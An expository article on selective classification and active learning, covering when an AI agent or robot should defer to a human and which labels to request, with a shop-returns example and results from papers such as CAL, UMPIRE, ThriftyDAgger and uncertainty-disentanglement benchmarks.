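Suppose a shop refunds recent purchases and exchanges older ones, and the agent has to learn the cut-off. It knows that a clerk refunded a jacket bought 12 days ago and exchanged one bought 31 days ago. Any cut-off between 12 and 31 days fits these two cases. All of those cut-offs give a refund at 8 days and an exchange at 40, so the agent can file both without risk. At 20 days, some give a refund and others an exchange, so the agent would be guessing if it acted alone. The clerk's answer would also help it learn the cut-off, because it would rule out all the cut-offs on one side of 20.

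This is the CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who described it in 1994. It keeps every rule that fits all the labels so far, predicts when those rules agree, and abstains and asks for a label when any two disagree. If the true rule is among the candidates, its predictions are never wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) notes that no other method that must never be wrong can have higher coverage, which is the share of cases a system handles itself. For example, a method that predicted at 20 days would be wrong under one of the cut-offs that still fit.

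The number of questions grows very slowly in this example. Banerjee, Halpern and Peters prove this in *Always Asking for Labels is Optimal (in a well-studied setting)* for purchases drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The agent has to ask about the t-th purchase only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier purchase on the same side. One or two of the first t purchases are the closest on their side, and each of the t is equally likely to be among them, so the chance of a question is between 1/t and 2/t. Over 10,000 purchases, the agent asks about 10 to 20 questions on average.

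*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) connects the two jobs in general, showing that a method that soon stops needing to abstain can be turned into an active learner that needs few labels. In CAL, for example, the probability of requesting a label for the next input is exactly the current abstention rate. If that rate falls roughly as 1/m after m inputs, the total number of labels requested after T inputs grows only as the logarithm of T, an exponential saving over labelling all T inputs. Conversely, an algorithm that keeps abstaining also keeps requesting labels.

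On some problems, CAL saves no labels because it has to ask about every input forever. Banerjee and colleagues describe one where the inputs have two features and lie along the curve y = 1/x, and the true rule separates the left branch from the right. A straight line can cut off any single point from all the others on its branch, so some line always fits every label so far but classifies the next point differently from the true rule. A learner that tolerated a few errors would need only a modest number of labels.

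### The same rule with noisy labels

Real labels are noisy, and a single label that contradicts the best rule would make CAL discard it. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) therefore keeps every rule whose error on the labelled data is within a margin of the lowest error found, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate. The paper's selective classifier, ILESS, predicts only where all the kept rules agree. Its active learner, Active-ILESS, requests labels only where its kept rules disagree and uses their agreed answer as the label everywhere else.

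How well either works depends on the disagreement coefficient. For each share r, consider the set of rules that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs. The coefficient is the share of inputs on which any of these rules disagree, divided by r, at its largest value over all r. For the refund cut-off, the rules in this set have cut-offs slightly earlier or later than the best one. Each differs from the best rule on at most a share r of purchases, and together they disagree on at most 2r, so the coefficient is 2.

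Suppose shoppers use 1,000 slang phrases equally often. The best rule treats all of them as refund requests, and each alternative makes an exception for one phrase. Each alternative differs from the best rule on only 0.1% of messages, but together the alternatives differ from it on all messages, so the coefficient is 1,000. A label for one phrase doesn't show how to treat the other 999, so the agent has to ask about every phrase.

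Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that three properties are equivalent: (1) the disagreement coefficient grows no faster than a power of log(1/r) as r shrinks, (2) a selective classifier that always matches the best rule when it answers can quickly reduce its abstentions, and (3) Active-ILESS needs exponentially fewer labels than ordinary training, up to a limit set by the noise.

That limit can keep both jobs from ever finishing. In one of their examples, adapted to the shop, every message is really an exchange request, and the agent has only two rules to choose from. One wrongly gives refunds for the first 5% of messages in some ordering, the other for the last 5%. Both rules are wrong 5% of the time, so no amount of data can show that either is better. A classifier guaranteed to match every best rule has to abstain on all 10% of messages where they differ, and a learner that requests a label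 wherever it abstains will keep requesting labels that can't help it choose between the rules.

The noisy version also has a weaker guarantee than the original. When ILESS answers, it gives the same answer as the best available rule, but that answer may be wrong. Once all the rules it has kept predict a refund for "doesn't fit", ILESS files a refund without asking, just as an agent that checks in only on epistemic uncertainty would. One signal can serve both purposes in the noise-free case because aleatoric uncertainty is zero, which makes total and epistemic uncertainty equal. With noise, disagreement among the rules tracks only the epistemic part.

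Agents also break other assumptions of the theory. Inputs must arrive independently from one distribution, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The theory treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that the system learns from each answer, which a frozen model doesn't. It also requires a way to check whether every remaining rule agrees. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv reduce that check to a constrained training problem, which they say is still difficult and would need heuristics. A developer with a neural network might train five models and check whether those agree, but they may agree only because all five learned the same mistake.

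A system that learns when to defer also has to learn where its helper is reliable. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives an example with two inputs and a person who always gives the same answer. Plain CAL never converges in this example and keeps requesting the person's prediction for one of the inputs.

### When the label replaces the prediction

In some systems, one request does both jobs by design. Amin, DeSalvo and Rostamizadeh (2021), in *Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions*, consider a website that screens videos for breaches of its rules. If a human reviewer judges a video, the site gets a training label and no longer needs the model's verdict on that video. The model's errors therefore matter only on the videos that nobody reviews. If r(x) is 1 when the system requests a label and 0 when it doesn't, and h is the model, the aim is to minimise

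E[L(h(x), y) | r(x) = 0]

where L is the loss from a wrong prediction.

A system that uses one signal for both jobs gets labels only for the cases it hands over, and those labels may reveal little about the cases it keeps. Suppose a returns agent sends a message to a clerk whenever its confidence is below 80%. The clerk's answers show how the agent would have done on the hard messages, but the agent will act only on the easy ones.

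Amin and colleagues prove that solving this problem can require more requests during training than the handover limit allows. Let ρ be the share of cases that the finished system may hand over, and let η be the lowest error rate that any permitted combination of model and handover rule could achieve on the rest. To learn at the usual statistical rate over T cases, a system may need on the order of (ρ + η)T requests. With a handover limit of 10%, a best error rate of 5% and 10,000 messages, that comes to 1,500 requests instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The system uses the extra 500 to learn about messages that the agent would otherwise have handled alone. After training, it can return to the 10% limit.

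Their algorithm, DPL-IWAL, makes these extra requests at random. It keeps a set of plausible combinations of model and handover rule, and it's more likely to request a label when those combinations would have very different losses on the input. It then weights each label by one divided by the probability of requesting it, so the label also represents similar inputs the algorithm skipped.

DPL-IWAL is too slow for large models, so Amin and colleagues also tested a simpler method on ten datasets. It averages the usual uncertainty score, which is how close the model's prediction is to 50/50, with a score from a second model. The second model predicts where the first will be wrong, based on the first model's mistakes on similar labelled examples. Each method could request labels for 20% of 20,000 examples. The table gives error rates for four of the datasets, measured on the test examples that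 the system handled itself.

| Dataset | Closeness to 50/50 | Predicted mistakes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| cod-rna | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| a9a | 8.9% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| HIGGS | 32.7% | 35.2% | 34.0% |

The combined score did best or tied for best on eight of the ten datasets. On the other two, a9a and HIGGS, closeness to 50/50 alone did better. Most of the model's errors on HIGGS were on predictions close to 50/50, so an ordinary uncertainty score found them. On cod-rna, the model also made many errors while confident.

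### Paying more for answers that teach something

Online decision mediation is a similar problem, but it has no separate training period, so every error counts from the first case. In the main example in *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022), a junior doctor proposes a diagnosis, and the system can accept it, suggest a different one, or call a senior doctor. Each call carries a fixed penalty, but it settles the case and gives the system the right answer to train on. If the system doesn't call, it never learns whether the diagnosis was correct.

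The obvious policy is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss for the current patient. The system learns a little as a side effect, since it calls the senior doctor about uncertain cases. But if the model is confidently wrong about some kind of patient, the system never calls about those patients, never gets the right answer and repeats the mistake. Standard exploration methods don't fix this, because they often try different diagnoses, and the system learns nothing from those unless it also calls.

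Jarrett and colleagues' method, UMPIRE, keeps the same policy but lowers the penalty for calling when the answer would be informative. It calculates the same mutual information as BALD, converts it into an upper bound on how much the model's expected loss could fall, and lowers the penalty in proportion to that bound. Like the two-term formula, UMPIRE adds the value of later cases to the value of the present one, but it uses a bound and a tuning constant instead of an estimate of the value for later cases.

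If a wrong return costs 1 and a clerk's time costs 0.5, then under the obvious policy the agent acts on both shoppers' messages, because the expected cost of acting on either is 0.4 by the five models' estimates. With UMPIRE, the agent still acts on "doesn't fit", because that message has a BALD score of 0 and so the cost of asking isn't discounted. For "like-for-like", UMPIRE's default setting discounts the cost of asking by about 64%, to 0.18, so the agent asks.

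UMPIRE had the lowest cumulative loss in all six of Jarrett and colleagues' test environments. The Alzheimer's test used data from real patients and a simulated junior doctor, whose diagnoses were altered at random half the time. Over 2,000 patients, the obvious policy accepted 305 wrong diagnoses, compared with 90 for UMPIRE. Part of the improvement came from calling more often. To isolate the effect of timing, they tested a policy that made extra calls at random, at a rate tuned to match UMPIRE's. It accepted 128 wrong diagnoses.

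UMPIRE's advantage shrank in a synthetic test as Jarrett and colleagues added noise to the expert's answers, because the uncertainty estimates increasingly failed to separate noise in the answers from the model's ignorance. UMPIRE also depends on the model's own beliefs. If all the plausible models agree on a wrong answer, the mutual information is zero, and so is the discount. Jarrett and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small chance of calling the expert regardless.

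Two theoretical papers study an agent that can ask a mentor for help in settings where mistakes may be permanent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has an excellent average score but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. When the agent asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do in that situation, which gives the agent both a safe action and an example to learn from.

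*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) covers environments where the agent's actions affect later states and may be impossible to undo. The agent decides when to rely on past examples by judging how similar its present state is to earlier ones. In both papers, the agent must do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. For example, an agent that asked 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million would have gone from asking on 1% of steps to 0.1%. These guarantees suit an agent with one patient mentor and a long series of related tasks better than an agent that meets each shopper once.

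### Robots that hand over control

Most practical experience with requests that do both jobs comes from robotics. In interactive imitation learning, a robot first learns from human demonstrations and then attempts the task. At some points a supervisor takes over by remote control. The supervisor's actions get the robot out of trouble, and the robot later trains on them.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot decide when to hand over control, subject to a budget.

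1. The developer trains several copies of the robot's control policy on different samples of the demonstrations. The variance among their proposed actions in a state is the novelty score.
2. A separate model estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from that state, counting later successes slightly less. One minus this estimate is the risk score.
3. The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of time steps. The method sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited would exceed it.
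4. The robot hands over control if either score passes its threshold.
5. The supervisor keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the supervisor's own and the risk is below its median for earlier states. This stricter condition prevents control from switching back and forth.
6. After each attempt, the policy trains on the supervisor's actions, and the risk model trains on everything that happened.

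Hoque and colleagues use two scores because each misses cases the other can catch. A robot may have seen hundreds of examples of threading a ring over a peg and still often fail, because the movement leaves little room for error. The copies of the policy agree in such a state, so the novelty score is low. The risk model is unreliable in states unlike those it trained on, but the novelty score can flag those states. The two scores roughly match the two jobs, since novelty shows where the robot lacks examples, which helps in choosing training labels, and risk shows where it is likely to fail, which helps in deciding when to check in.

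In the main simulated test, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with versions of it that lack one score and with three earlier methods. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor watches constantly and decides when to step in. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger hand control to the supervisor when they predict that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's.

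| Method | Supervisor's actions per training attempt | Success alone after training | Success with help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| Without novelty | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| Without risk | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| SafeDAgger | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |

Removing either score lowered the robot's success rate by 24 percentage points. However, ThriftyDAgger's supervisor performed more than five times as many actions per successful attempt as the supervisor of the version without the risk score, so some of the gap between those two may come from ThriftyDAgger having more examples. Removing the novelty score gives a fairer comparison, because that version received nearly as much help as the full method.

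With help available, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts when it relied on novelty alone, but in only 12 of 20 when it relied on risk alone. This is surprising because a failure matters more than a lesson after release, which would seem to favor the risk score. The risk-only robot asked for help about once in three successful attempts, while the novelty-only robot asked more than once per attempt. The lower success rate with risk alone fits Hoque and colleagues' warning about the risk model in unfamiliar states, although 20 attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely.

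The 1% budget also applies to each score separately, so the total can be higher. In this test, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, or nearly 2% in total.

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game. On average, participants using ThriftyDAgger stepped in 7.9 times, the robots completed 9.2 tasks, and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next-best method that let the robots ask for help, participants stepped in 10.0 times, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, and the participants found 20.9 pairs. With SafeDAgger, participants stepped in 22.1 times and the robots completed 3.0 tasks. On a physical robot routing a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and in all 15 with help.

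ThriftyDAgger thus uses the same two scores in training and deployment, but the thresholds can differ. Hoque and colleagues suggest a larger budget in training than in deployment, when the robot usually performs better, and a smaller one at night, when fewer operators are available.

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and Ferranti, 2025) gets more training data from each request by having the robot show the teacher its plan and how uncertain it is. If the plan is good, the teacher only has to approve it, and it becomes a new demonstration. If the plan would be right for a different instruction, the teacher can relabel it with that instruction, and the robot can train on that too. The robot also chooses which stored examples to practise again, based on its uncertainty, its success on them and their age.

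ASkDAgger adjusts its threshold to keep a chosen measure near a target, rather than setting the threshold from a budget. The measure can be sensitivity (the share of failing plans that the robot asks about), specificity (the share of successful plans that it carries out without asking), or the success rate, for which the target is a minimum. With a sensitivity target of 90%, the robot should ask about nine in ten of the plans that would fail, however many questions that takes. Such a target suits deployment better than a labelling budget because it refers directly to failures or needless questions.

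Both methods need a supervisor during training. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) instead obtains an uncertainty score from a robot policy trained only on recorded demonstrations. The policy is a diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and repeatedly removes noise until the action is usable. At each step of a task, the method samples positions near the robot's gripper and uses the policy's noise predictor to find the direction each position should move. The score is low if the directions all agree, and high if they form groups that point different ways or vary widely within a group. When the score exceeds a threshold, the robot calls an operator, who takes over for several steps.

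The robot can save the operator's actions and train on them later. He and colleagues report that, in simulated and physical tests, their method needed fewer interventions and performed better than other learned methods of asking for help. Training on the saved actions also improved the robot with less data than training on more full demonstrations.

Their score doesn't separate the two types of uncertainty. Suppose half of the demonstrators go left around an obstacle and half go right. The arrows point in opposite directions, so the score is high even though either route works. An operator can resolve this immediately by choosing a side, but another demonstration won't make the demonstrators agree. The score may therefore be more reliable for deciding when to ask for help than for choosing which examples the robot needs.

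### Choosing labels for a model that will abstain

A developer can also choose labels with later abstentions in mind, without using one request for both jobs. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that is given a new kind of data after training. The developer can get a few labels for the new data, and the finished model may abstain on the cases it is least confident about. A label is then most useful if it helps the model answer more cases correctly or rank its doubtful cases more accurately.

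ASPEST averages the predictions of several snapshots of the model saved during training, which makes its confidence more reliable. It also trains on its own confident predictions for unlabelled data as if they were true labels. Success is measured by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which averages the accuracy on answered cases over every possible level of abstention. In one test, a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in photographs. With 100 labels, ASPEST scored 88.84%, compared with 79.36% for the best earlier method. The gain isn't due to label choice alone, because ASPEST also changes how the model trains.

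### Confident errors that never come up

In the noise-free theory, a system is always right when it answers without asking. Practical systems have no such guarantee, so errors in the answers that nobody checks can go unnoticed.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 messages from shoppers a month. It asks about the 1,000 on which it is least confident and acts alone on the other 9,000. In 450 of those 9,000, the shopper writes "credit me" and wants a voucher to exchange for something else, but the agent is confident that the shopper wants a refund. The agent never asks about these messages, so it never gets a label that could correct it. It will make the same 450 errors next month, however many labels it collects about other messages.

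Retraining on the answers can also distort the agent's predictions. Suppose half of the 1,000 uncertain messages turn out to be exchange requests, compared with 1,500 of the other 9,000. Then 20% of all shoppers want an exchange, but 50% of those in the new training data do. A model trained mainly on these answers could start to predict too many exchanges among messages it used to handle well. It would also use its new estimates to choose the next month's questions, and so the next month's training data.

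One remedy is to audit a random 2% of the confident cases, which adds 180 checks a month and should find about nine of the 450 errors. At $1 per check, the audits cost $180 a month, while the errors cost $9,000 at $20 each. A clerk could do the checks after the agent has filed the returns, which would avoid interrupting shoppers but wouldn't prevent the errors that the clerk finds.

Importance weighting corrects the distortion in the training data by giving each label a weight of one divided by its chance of being collected. The agent always asked about uncertain messages, so those labels have a weight of 1. Each audited message had a 2% chance, so its label has a weight of 50. The audits should find about 30 exchange requests, which count as 1,500. Adding the 500 from the uncertain messages gives 2,000 out of 10,000, which is the correct 20%. If every message has some chance of selection,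 a learner that uses these weights can approach the best available rule as labels accumulate, while a learner that asks only about uncertain cases may settle on a worse one.

However, the weights make estimates less stable. The shop will find nine "credit me" errors in its audits on average, but it could easily find six or twelve and estimate the total at 300 or 600. If it audited only 0.1% of confident messages, each label would count 1,000 times, and one unusual message could noticeably change the model. DPL-IWAL reduces this problem by making more of its random requests where its plausible models' losses would differ, but it still needs many requests beyond the normal handover limit.

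Audits are also poor at finding rare errors. If only ten messages a month contained "credit me", a 2% audit would miss all of them in about four months out of five. Checking every confident message would find them at once, but would cost $9,000 a month to prevent $200 of losses. If a rare error could have serious consequences, a shop could audit the type of action involved more heavily, for instance by checking all refunds above $1,000.

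An agent can't work out the right audit rate from its own uncertainty. If it is confident about "credit me" and all its plausible models agree, it will estimate that an answer has almost no value for the current return or for later ones. Both estimates come from the beliefs the audit is meant to check, so the developer has to set the rate.

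## Whether the same score is best for both jobs

An audit catches some of the errors that an uncertainty score misses, but the developer still has to choose the score. Paplhám and colleagues work out which score would be best for each task if the developer knew the true probabilities.

| What the developer wants | Ideal score for input x |
|---|---|
| To abstain so that the answers given contain the fewest errors | Total uncertainty, T(x) |
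| To abstain so that the answers given contain the least avoidable error | Epistemic uncertainty, E(x) |
| To pick the label that most improves the retrained model | Expected error reduction |

Avoidable error is the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make from the same input. Total uncertainty suits an agent that can ask the shopper, but if the only person available is a clerk who sees the same words as the agent, epistemic uncertainty is the better score.

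Epistemic uncertainty, E(x), measures the avoidable error on x alone, while expected error reduction covers avoidable error on all the inputs the model will face. The two can differ sharply, as they did for the wholesaler's "Process under clause 9".

### A weighted sum for abstaining

Suppose a shop wants its agent to handle as many messages as possible while keeping the error rate under one limit and the avoidable error under another. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is to act when

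(1 − λ)·A(x) + λ·E(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2 the two parts count equally, so the rule ranks messages by total uncertainty. At λ = 1 only epistemic uncertainty counts. The same family of rules is optimal if the shop instead fixes the coverage and minimises one kind of error under a limit on the other.

The proof assigns a nonnegative multiplier to each limit, u for error and v for avoidable error. The aleatoric part of a message's risk, A(x), counts toward only the first limit, while the epistemic part, E(x), counts toward both, so the penalty for acting on the message is u·A(x) + (u + v)·E(x). The epistemic part therefore always gets at least as much weight as the aleatoric part. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the epistemic part a weight of λ = (u + v)/(2u + v), which is 2/3 if the multipliers are equal.

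The choice of λ matters in the following example, where the shop now offers repairs too. Of the shoppers who write "not happy with it", 40% want a refund, 30% an exchange and 30% a repair, and the agent correctly picks the refund. Of those who write "switch me over", 55% want an exchange and 45% a refund, but the agent picks the refund.

| Message | A | E | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 1 |
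|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not happy with it" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0 |
| "Switch me over" | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.240 | 0.100 |

If the agent may hand over only one of these, it should hand over "not happy with it" when λ is below 0.6 and "switch me over" when λ is above 0.6. The example depends on the third option, because with only refunds and exchanges, total uncertainty (T) exceeds 0.5 exactly when the agent picks the less likely answer, and the avoidable error is then 2T − 1. In that case, ranking by the true total uncertainty would be ideal for both kinds of abstaining.

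Helpers don't appear in the theorem, but its weights fit them well. Suppose a clerk can remove all of the epistemic error and, by looking up the shopper's past orders, a share s of the aleatoric error. Handing over to the clerk then removes s·A(x) + E(x) of the error, which corresponds to λ = 1/(1 + s). The value of λ is 1/2 for a shopper who knows the answer (s = 1) and 1 for a clerk who sees only the message (s = 0).

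No value of λ gives the ideal score for choosing which inputs to label, because A(x) and E(x) describe only the input x, and how useful its label is also depends on all the other inputs.

### A curve with three kinds of difficulty

Paplhám and colleagues built a problem in which each ideal score has an exact formula, to show how much the scores can differ. A model learns a curve from 50 noisy points, with x running from 0.01 to 1. On the left, the curve oscillates quickly and the noise is small. On the right, the curve is smooth but the noise is large. Training points are scarce around x = 0.4. The researchers then use each score to select the 20% of inputs where it is highest.

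Total uncertainty selects the noisy inputs on the right, and epistemic uncertainty selects those where the fitted curve is far from the true one. The two selections share about two-fifths of their inputs. Expected error reduction and BALD each select the inputs where a label would help most by its own measure, and each shares at most 2% of its selection with total uncertainty. The agent would check in almost entirely on inputs that the developer shouldn't label. The problem deliberately separates the three difficulties, so real data should usually produce more overlap.

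### Fourteen methods compared

Paplhám and colleagues then tested fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on real data. Measuring avoidable error requires the true probability of each answer, so they used datasets in which several people had labelled each item. The share of people who chose a label serves as an estimate of its true probability. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. In the active-learning test, each method started with 1,000 labelled photographs and chose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds.

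Each rank correlation in the table compares the methods' rankings on two tasks using CIFAR-10H. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Tasks compared | Abstention judged by log loss | By Brier loss | By right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing labels; abstaining to reduce error | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Choosing labels; abstaining to reduce avoidable error | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
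| The two kinds of abstaining | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Repeating a task with another random seed gave nearly the same order of methods, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99, so luck in training doesn't explain the disagreement between tasks. But with only fourteen methods, any correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the comparison could miss a moderate agreement.

Some methods did well at one job and badly at the other. In the next table, the labelling result is test accuracy averaged over the nine rounds. The abstention result measures how well the method ordered its errors, with 0 for the ideal order and 1 for a random one.

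| Method | Labelling result (rank) | Abstention result (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (five separately trained networks) | 83.1% (1) | 0.616 (7) |
| Evidential network (outputs a distribution over probabilities) | 80.7% (3) | 0.188 (1) |
| DDU (measures distance from the training data) | 67.3% (13) | 0.311 (4) |
| Variational network (learns a distribution for each weight) | 62.3% (14) | 0.293 (3) |

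These rankings overstate the conflict in two ways. Each method retrains its own network, so the variational network may have come last because it learns slowly from few labels, even if it chooses them well. The abstention results also use each method's epistemic estimate, although total uncertainty is the ideal score for reducing errors. If we rank the methods by their abstention results with total uncertainty, the correlation with the labelling ranking rises from 0.15 to about 0.43.

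An uncertainty method's ability to spot unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide to how well it will do either job, though developers sometimes choose methods this way. The ideal score for spotting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common an input is in training and elsewhere, not on the model's errors. On CIFAR-10H, its ranking of inputs had a correlation of about 0.35 with the ranking for labelling and at most 0.18 with the ranking for avoidable error under log loss.

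### How much a shared score loses

A developer usually has one model and wants to know what happens if both jobs use the same score from it. Paplhám and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison, and the table shows some of them for the same photographs, with each answer counted only as right or wrong. Randomly choosing which photographs to label gave 77.6%.

| Method | Labels chosen by epistemic score | Labels chosen by total score | Abstaining by epistemic score | Abstaining by total score |
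|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 83.4% | 83.1% | 0.616 | 0.275 |
| Evidential network | 80.7% | 80.6% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Laplace approximation | 79.3% | 78.2% | 0.981 | 0.315 |
| DropConnect | 76.1% | 81.1% | 0.832 | 0.325 |

Using total uncertainty for both jobs loses very little here. For abstaining, it was at least as good as the epistemic score with all fourteen methods. For choosing labels, it was at least as good with eight of the thirteen methods that had both results, and at most 1.1 percentage points worse with the other five. Using the epistemic score for both jobs can make abstention much worse. With the Laplace approximation, which adds uncertainty to the last layer of a trained network, the epistemic score ranked photographs almost at random. A likely reason is that this score is zero whenever all the sampled networks have the same top answer, which leaves many photographs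 tied.

Total uncertainty does so well partly because most of these photographs are clear. Under log loss, avoidable error made up 69% of the typical network's total error, and its rank correlation with the true total was 0.99. The result could easily reverse in a pool full of ambiguous messages like "doesn't fit".

Other experiments by Paplhám and colleagues suggest that it does. They used seven sets of photographs that people often label differently, with subjects such as plankton and tree species. They chose training labels by the current model's true uncertainty, which they calculated from the human labels. When each photograph came with one label, choosing by true total uncertainty did worse than choosing at random on six of the datasets, by up to 6.4 percentage points, and tied on the seventh.

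True epistemic uncertainty also did worse on average than random selection on six of the seven datasets. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its predictions, beat it in 79 of 81 comparisons, including some where the network trained on the full spread of human labels. A high value means the model is wrong about a photograph, but the photograph may be too odd to teach it anything about others. By the final round, however, the labels chosen by true epistemic uncertainty had produced a more accurate model than random labels on five of the seven datasets.

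A better estimate of the current model's error is therefore not necessarily a good guide to which examples to label. The developer also has to estimate what the model would learn from each label.

As a model improves, the scores that work well for one kind of abstaining can stop working well for the other. On one of the tree datasets, networks that trained on a single label per photograph had a typical avoidable share of 59%, and the methods ranked almost identically on the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.98. For networks that trained on the full spread of human labels, the avoidable share was only 23%, and the correlation fell to 0.25. An agent that has learned the shoppers' slang will make most of its remaining errors on messages that leave something out. An epistemic score that worked for check-ins early on would then miss most of those errors.

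### Matching the score to the loss

Total and epistemic uncertainty each come in several versions, depending on how the developer measures error. Hofman and colleagues prove that, for abstention, the system should rank inputs by expected loss, using the same loss function that is used to score its answers. The expected loss is one minus the probability of the most likely answer if answers are scored as right or wrong, and entropy if they are scored with log loss.

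They tested this with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, on two datasets, one of forest cover types and one of poker hands. The table gives the error rate on the answered cases, averaged over all levels of abstention.

| Score used to abstain | Forest cover | Poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| Total, right-or-wrong version | 20.4% | 15.6% |
| Total, entropy | 23.4% | 17.1% |
| Epistemic, right-or-wrong version | 23.3% | 19.3% |
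| Epistemic, mutual information (BALD) | 27.6% | 22.4% |

A developer who reused BALD scores for abstention would add about seven percentage points to the average error rate in both tests. Choosing the wrong version of total uncertainty adds less, 3.0 points on forest cover and 1.5 on poker hands. When Hofman and colleagues judged the forests by log loss or Brier loss, any advantage of the matching score over the closest alternative was within the variation between runs.

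In experiments on choosing labels, the right-or-wrong version of epistemic uncertainty did best on six image datasets. It doesn't count disagreement that wouldn't change the answer. Suppose three models give "refund" a probability of 0.95 for a message and two give it 0.55. All five would label the message "refund", so this score is 0. BALD is 0.17 bits, so selecting by BALD might send the message to an annotator.

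Hofman and colleagues show the advantage only as learning curves, but Paplhám and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give a rough idea of its size. The two epistemic scores gave different labelling results with nine methods. The right-or-wrong version did better with seven of them and the log-loss version with two. Six of the seven gains were below one percentage point, about as much as results vary between random seeds. The choice of loss seems to matter more for abstaining than for labelling.

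### The dispute over separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Using epistemic uncertainty for one job and total uncertainty for the other assumes that a method can tell ignorance from noise. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods and concluded that none could. Twelve of the methods produce separate estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (noise) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance). On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, so an image with a high value for one usually had a high value for the other.

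Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated the reply that the true quantities may be correlated too. ImageNet contains fewer examples of ambiguous images, so models should have more epistemic uncertainty about them. To estimate this effect, they compared the disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates and found a correlation of at most 0.45. Two separate scores, one of which measured distance from the training data, had a correlation of only 0.15. However, they had tuned the distance score to detect the same kind of image corruption they used to test it, and it no longer performed best when the corruption was stronger.

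Paplhám and colleagues measured the true correlation by comparing networks' predictions with repeated human labels. On CIFAR-10H it was 0.87, so highly correlated estimates on that dataset are mostly correct. On their nine other datasets with repeated labels, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.68, depending on the dataset and how the networks were trained. The earlier figure of 0.45 may also be too low, because it relies on the models' own epistemic estimates, and errors in those estimates would weaken the correlation.

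Correlation alone therefore can't settle the dispute. Paplhám and colleagues propose testing whether two estimates lead to better decisions than one. For each method, they found the weighted sums of its two estimates that came closest to the best possible trade-offs between coverage, error and avoidable error. They scored the remaining gap from 0 (ideal) to 1 (random). On the two datasets where total and avoidable error clearly differed, the best sums typically left gaps of 0.40 and 0.28, only 4% and 9% smaller than those left by the best single estimate.

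So the 2024 conclusion still largely holds, although the evidence first offered for it was weak. Current methods gain little from separating the two estimates, even where separation should help. A shop that uses an epistemic score to choose which messages to label will probably choose some "doesn't fit" messages.

### Choosing labels for a model that will abstain

Even a developer who ignores that distinction and uses the model's confidence for both jobs has to use it differently in each. In *Value-Aware Active Learning*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues studied text classifiers that abstain when their confidence is too low. A correct answer earns 1, an error loses k, and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when its confidence is above k/(k + 1). At k = 8 the threshold is 0.89. Uncertainty sampling uses the labelling budget on the messages the model is least sure about, and the model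 will abstain on most of those anyway.

Sayin and colleagues proposed labelling the messages whose confidence is closest to the threshold instead. The table gives the average value per message for a simple classifier that detects hate speech in tweets, with labels collected in batches of 30.

| Loss from an error, k | Threshold | Most uncertain labelled | Random | Closest to threshold labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
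| 0 | Never abstains | 0.896 | 0.865 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.574 | 0.585 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.191 | 0.408 | 0.502 |

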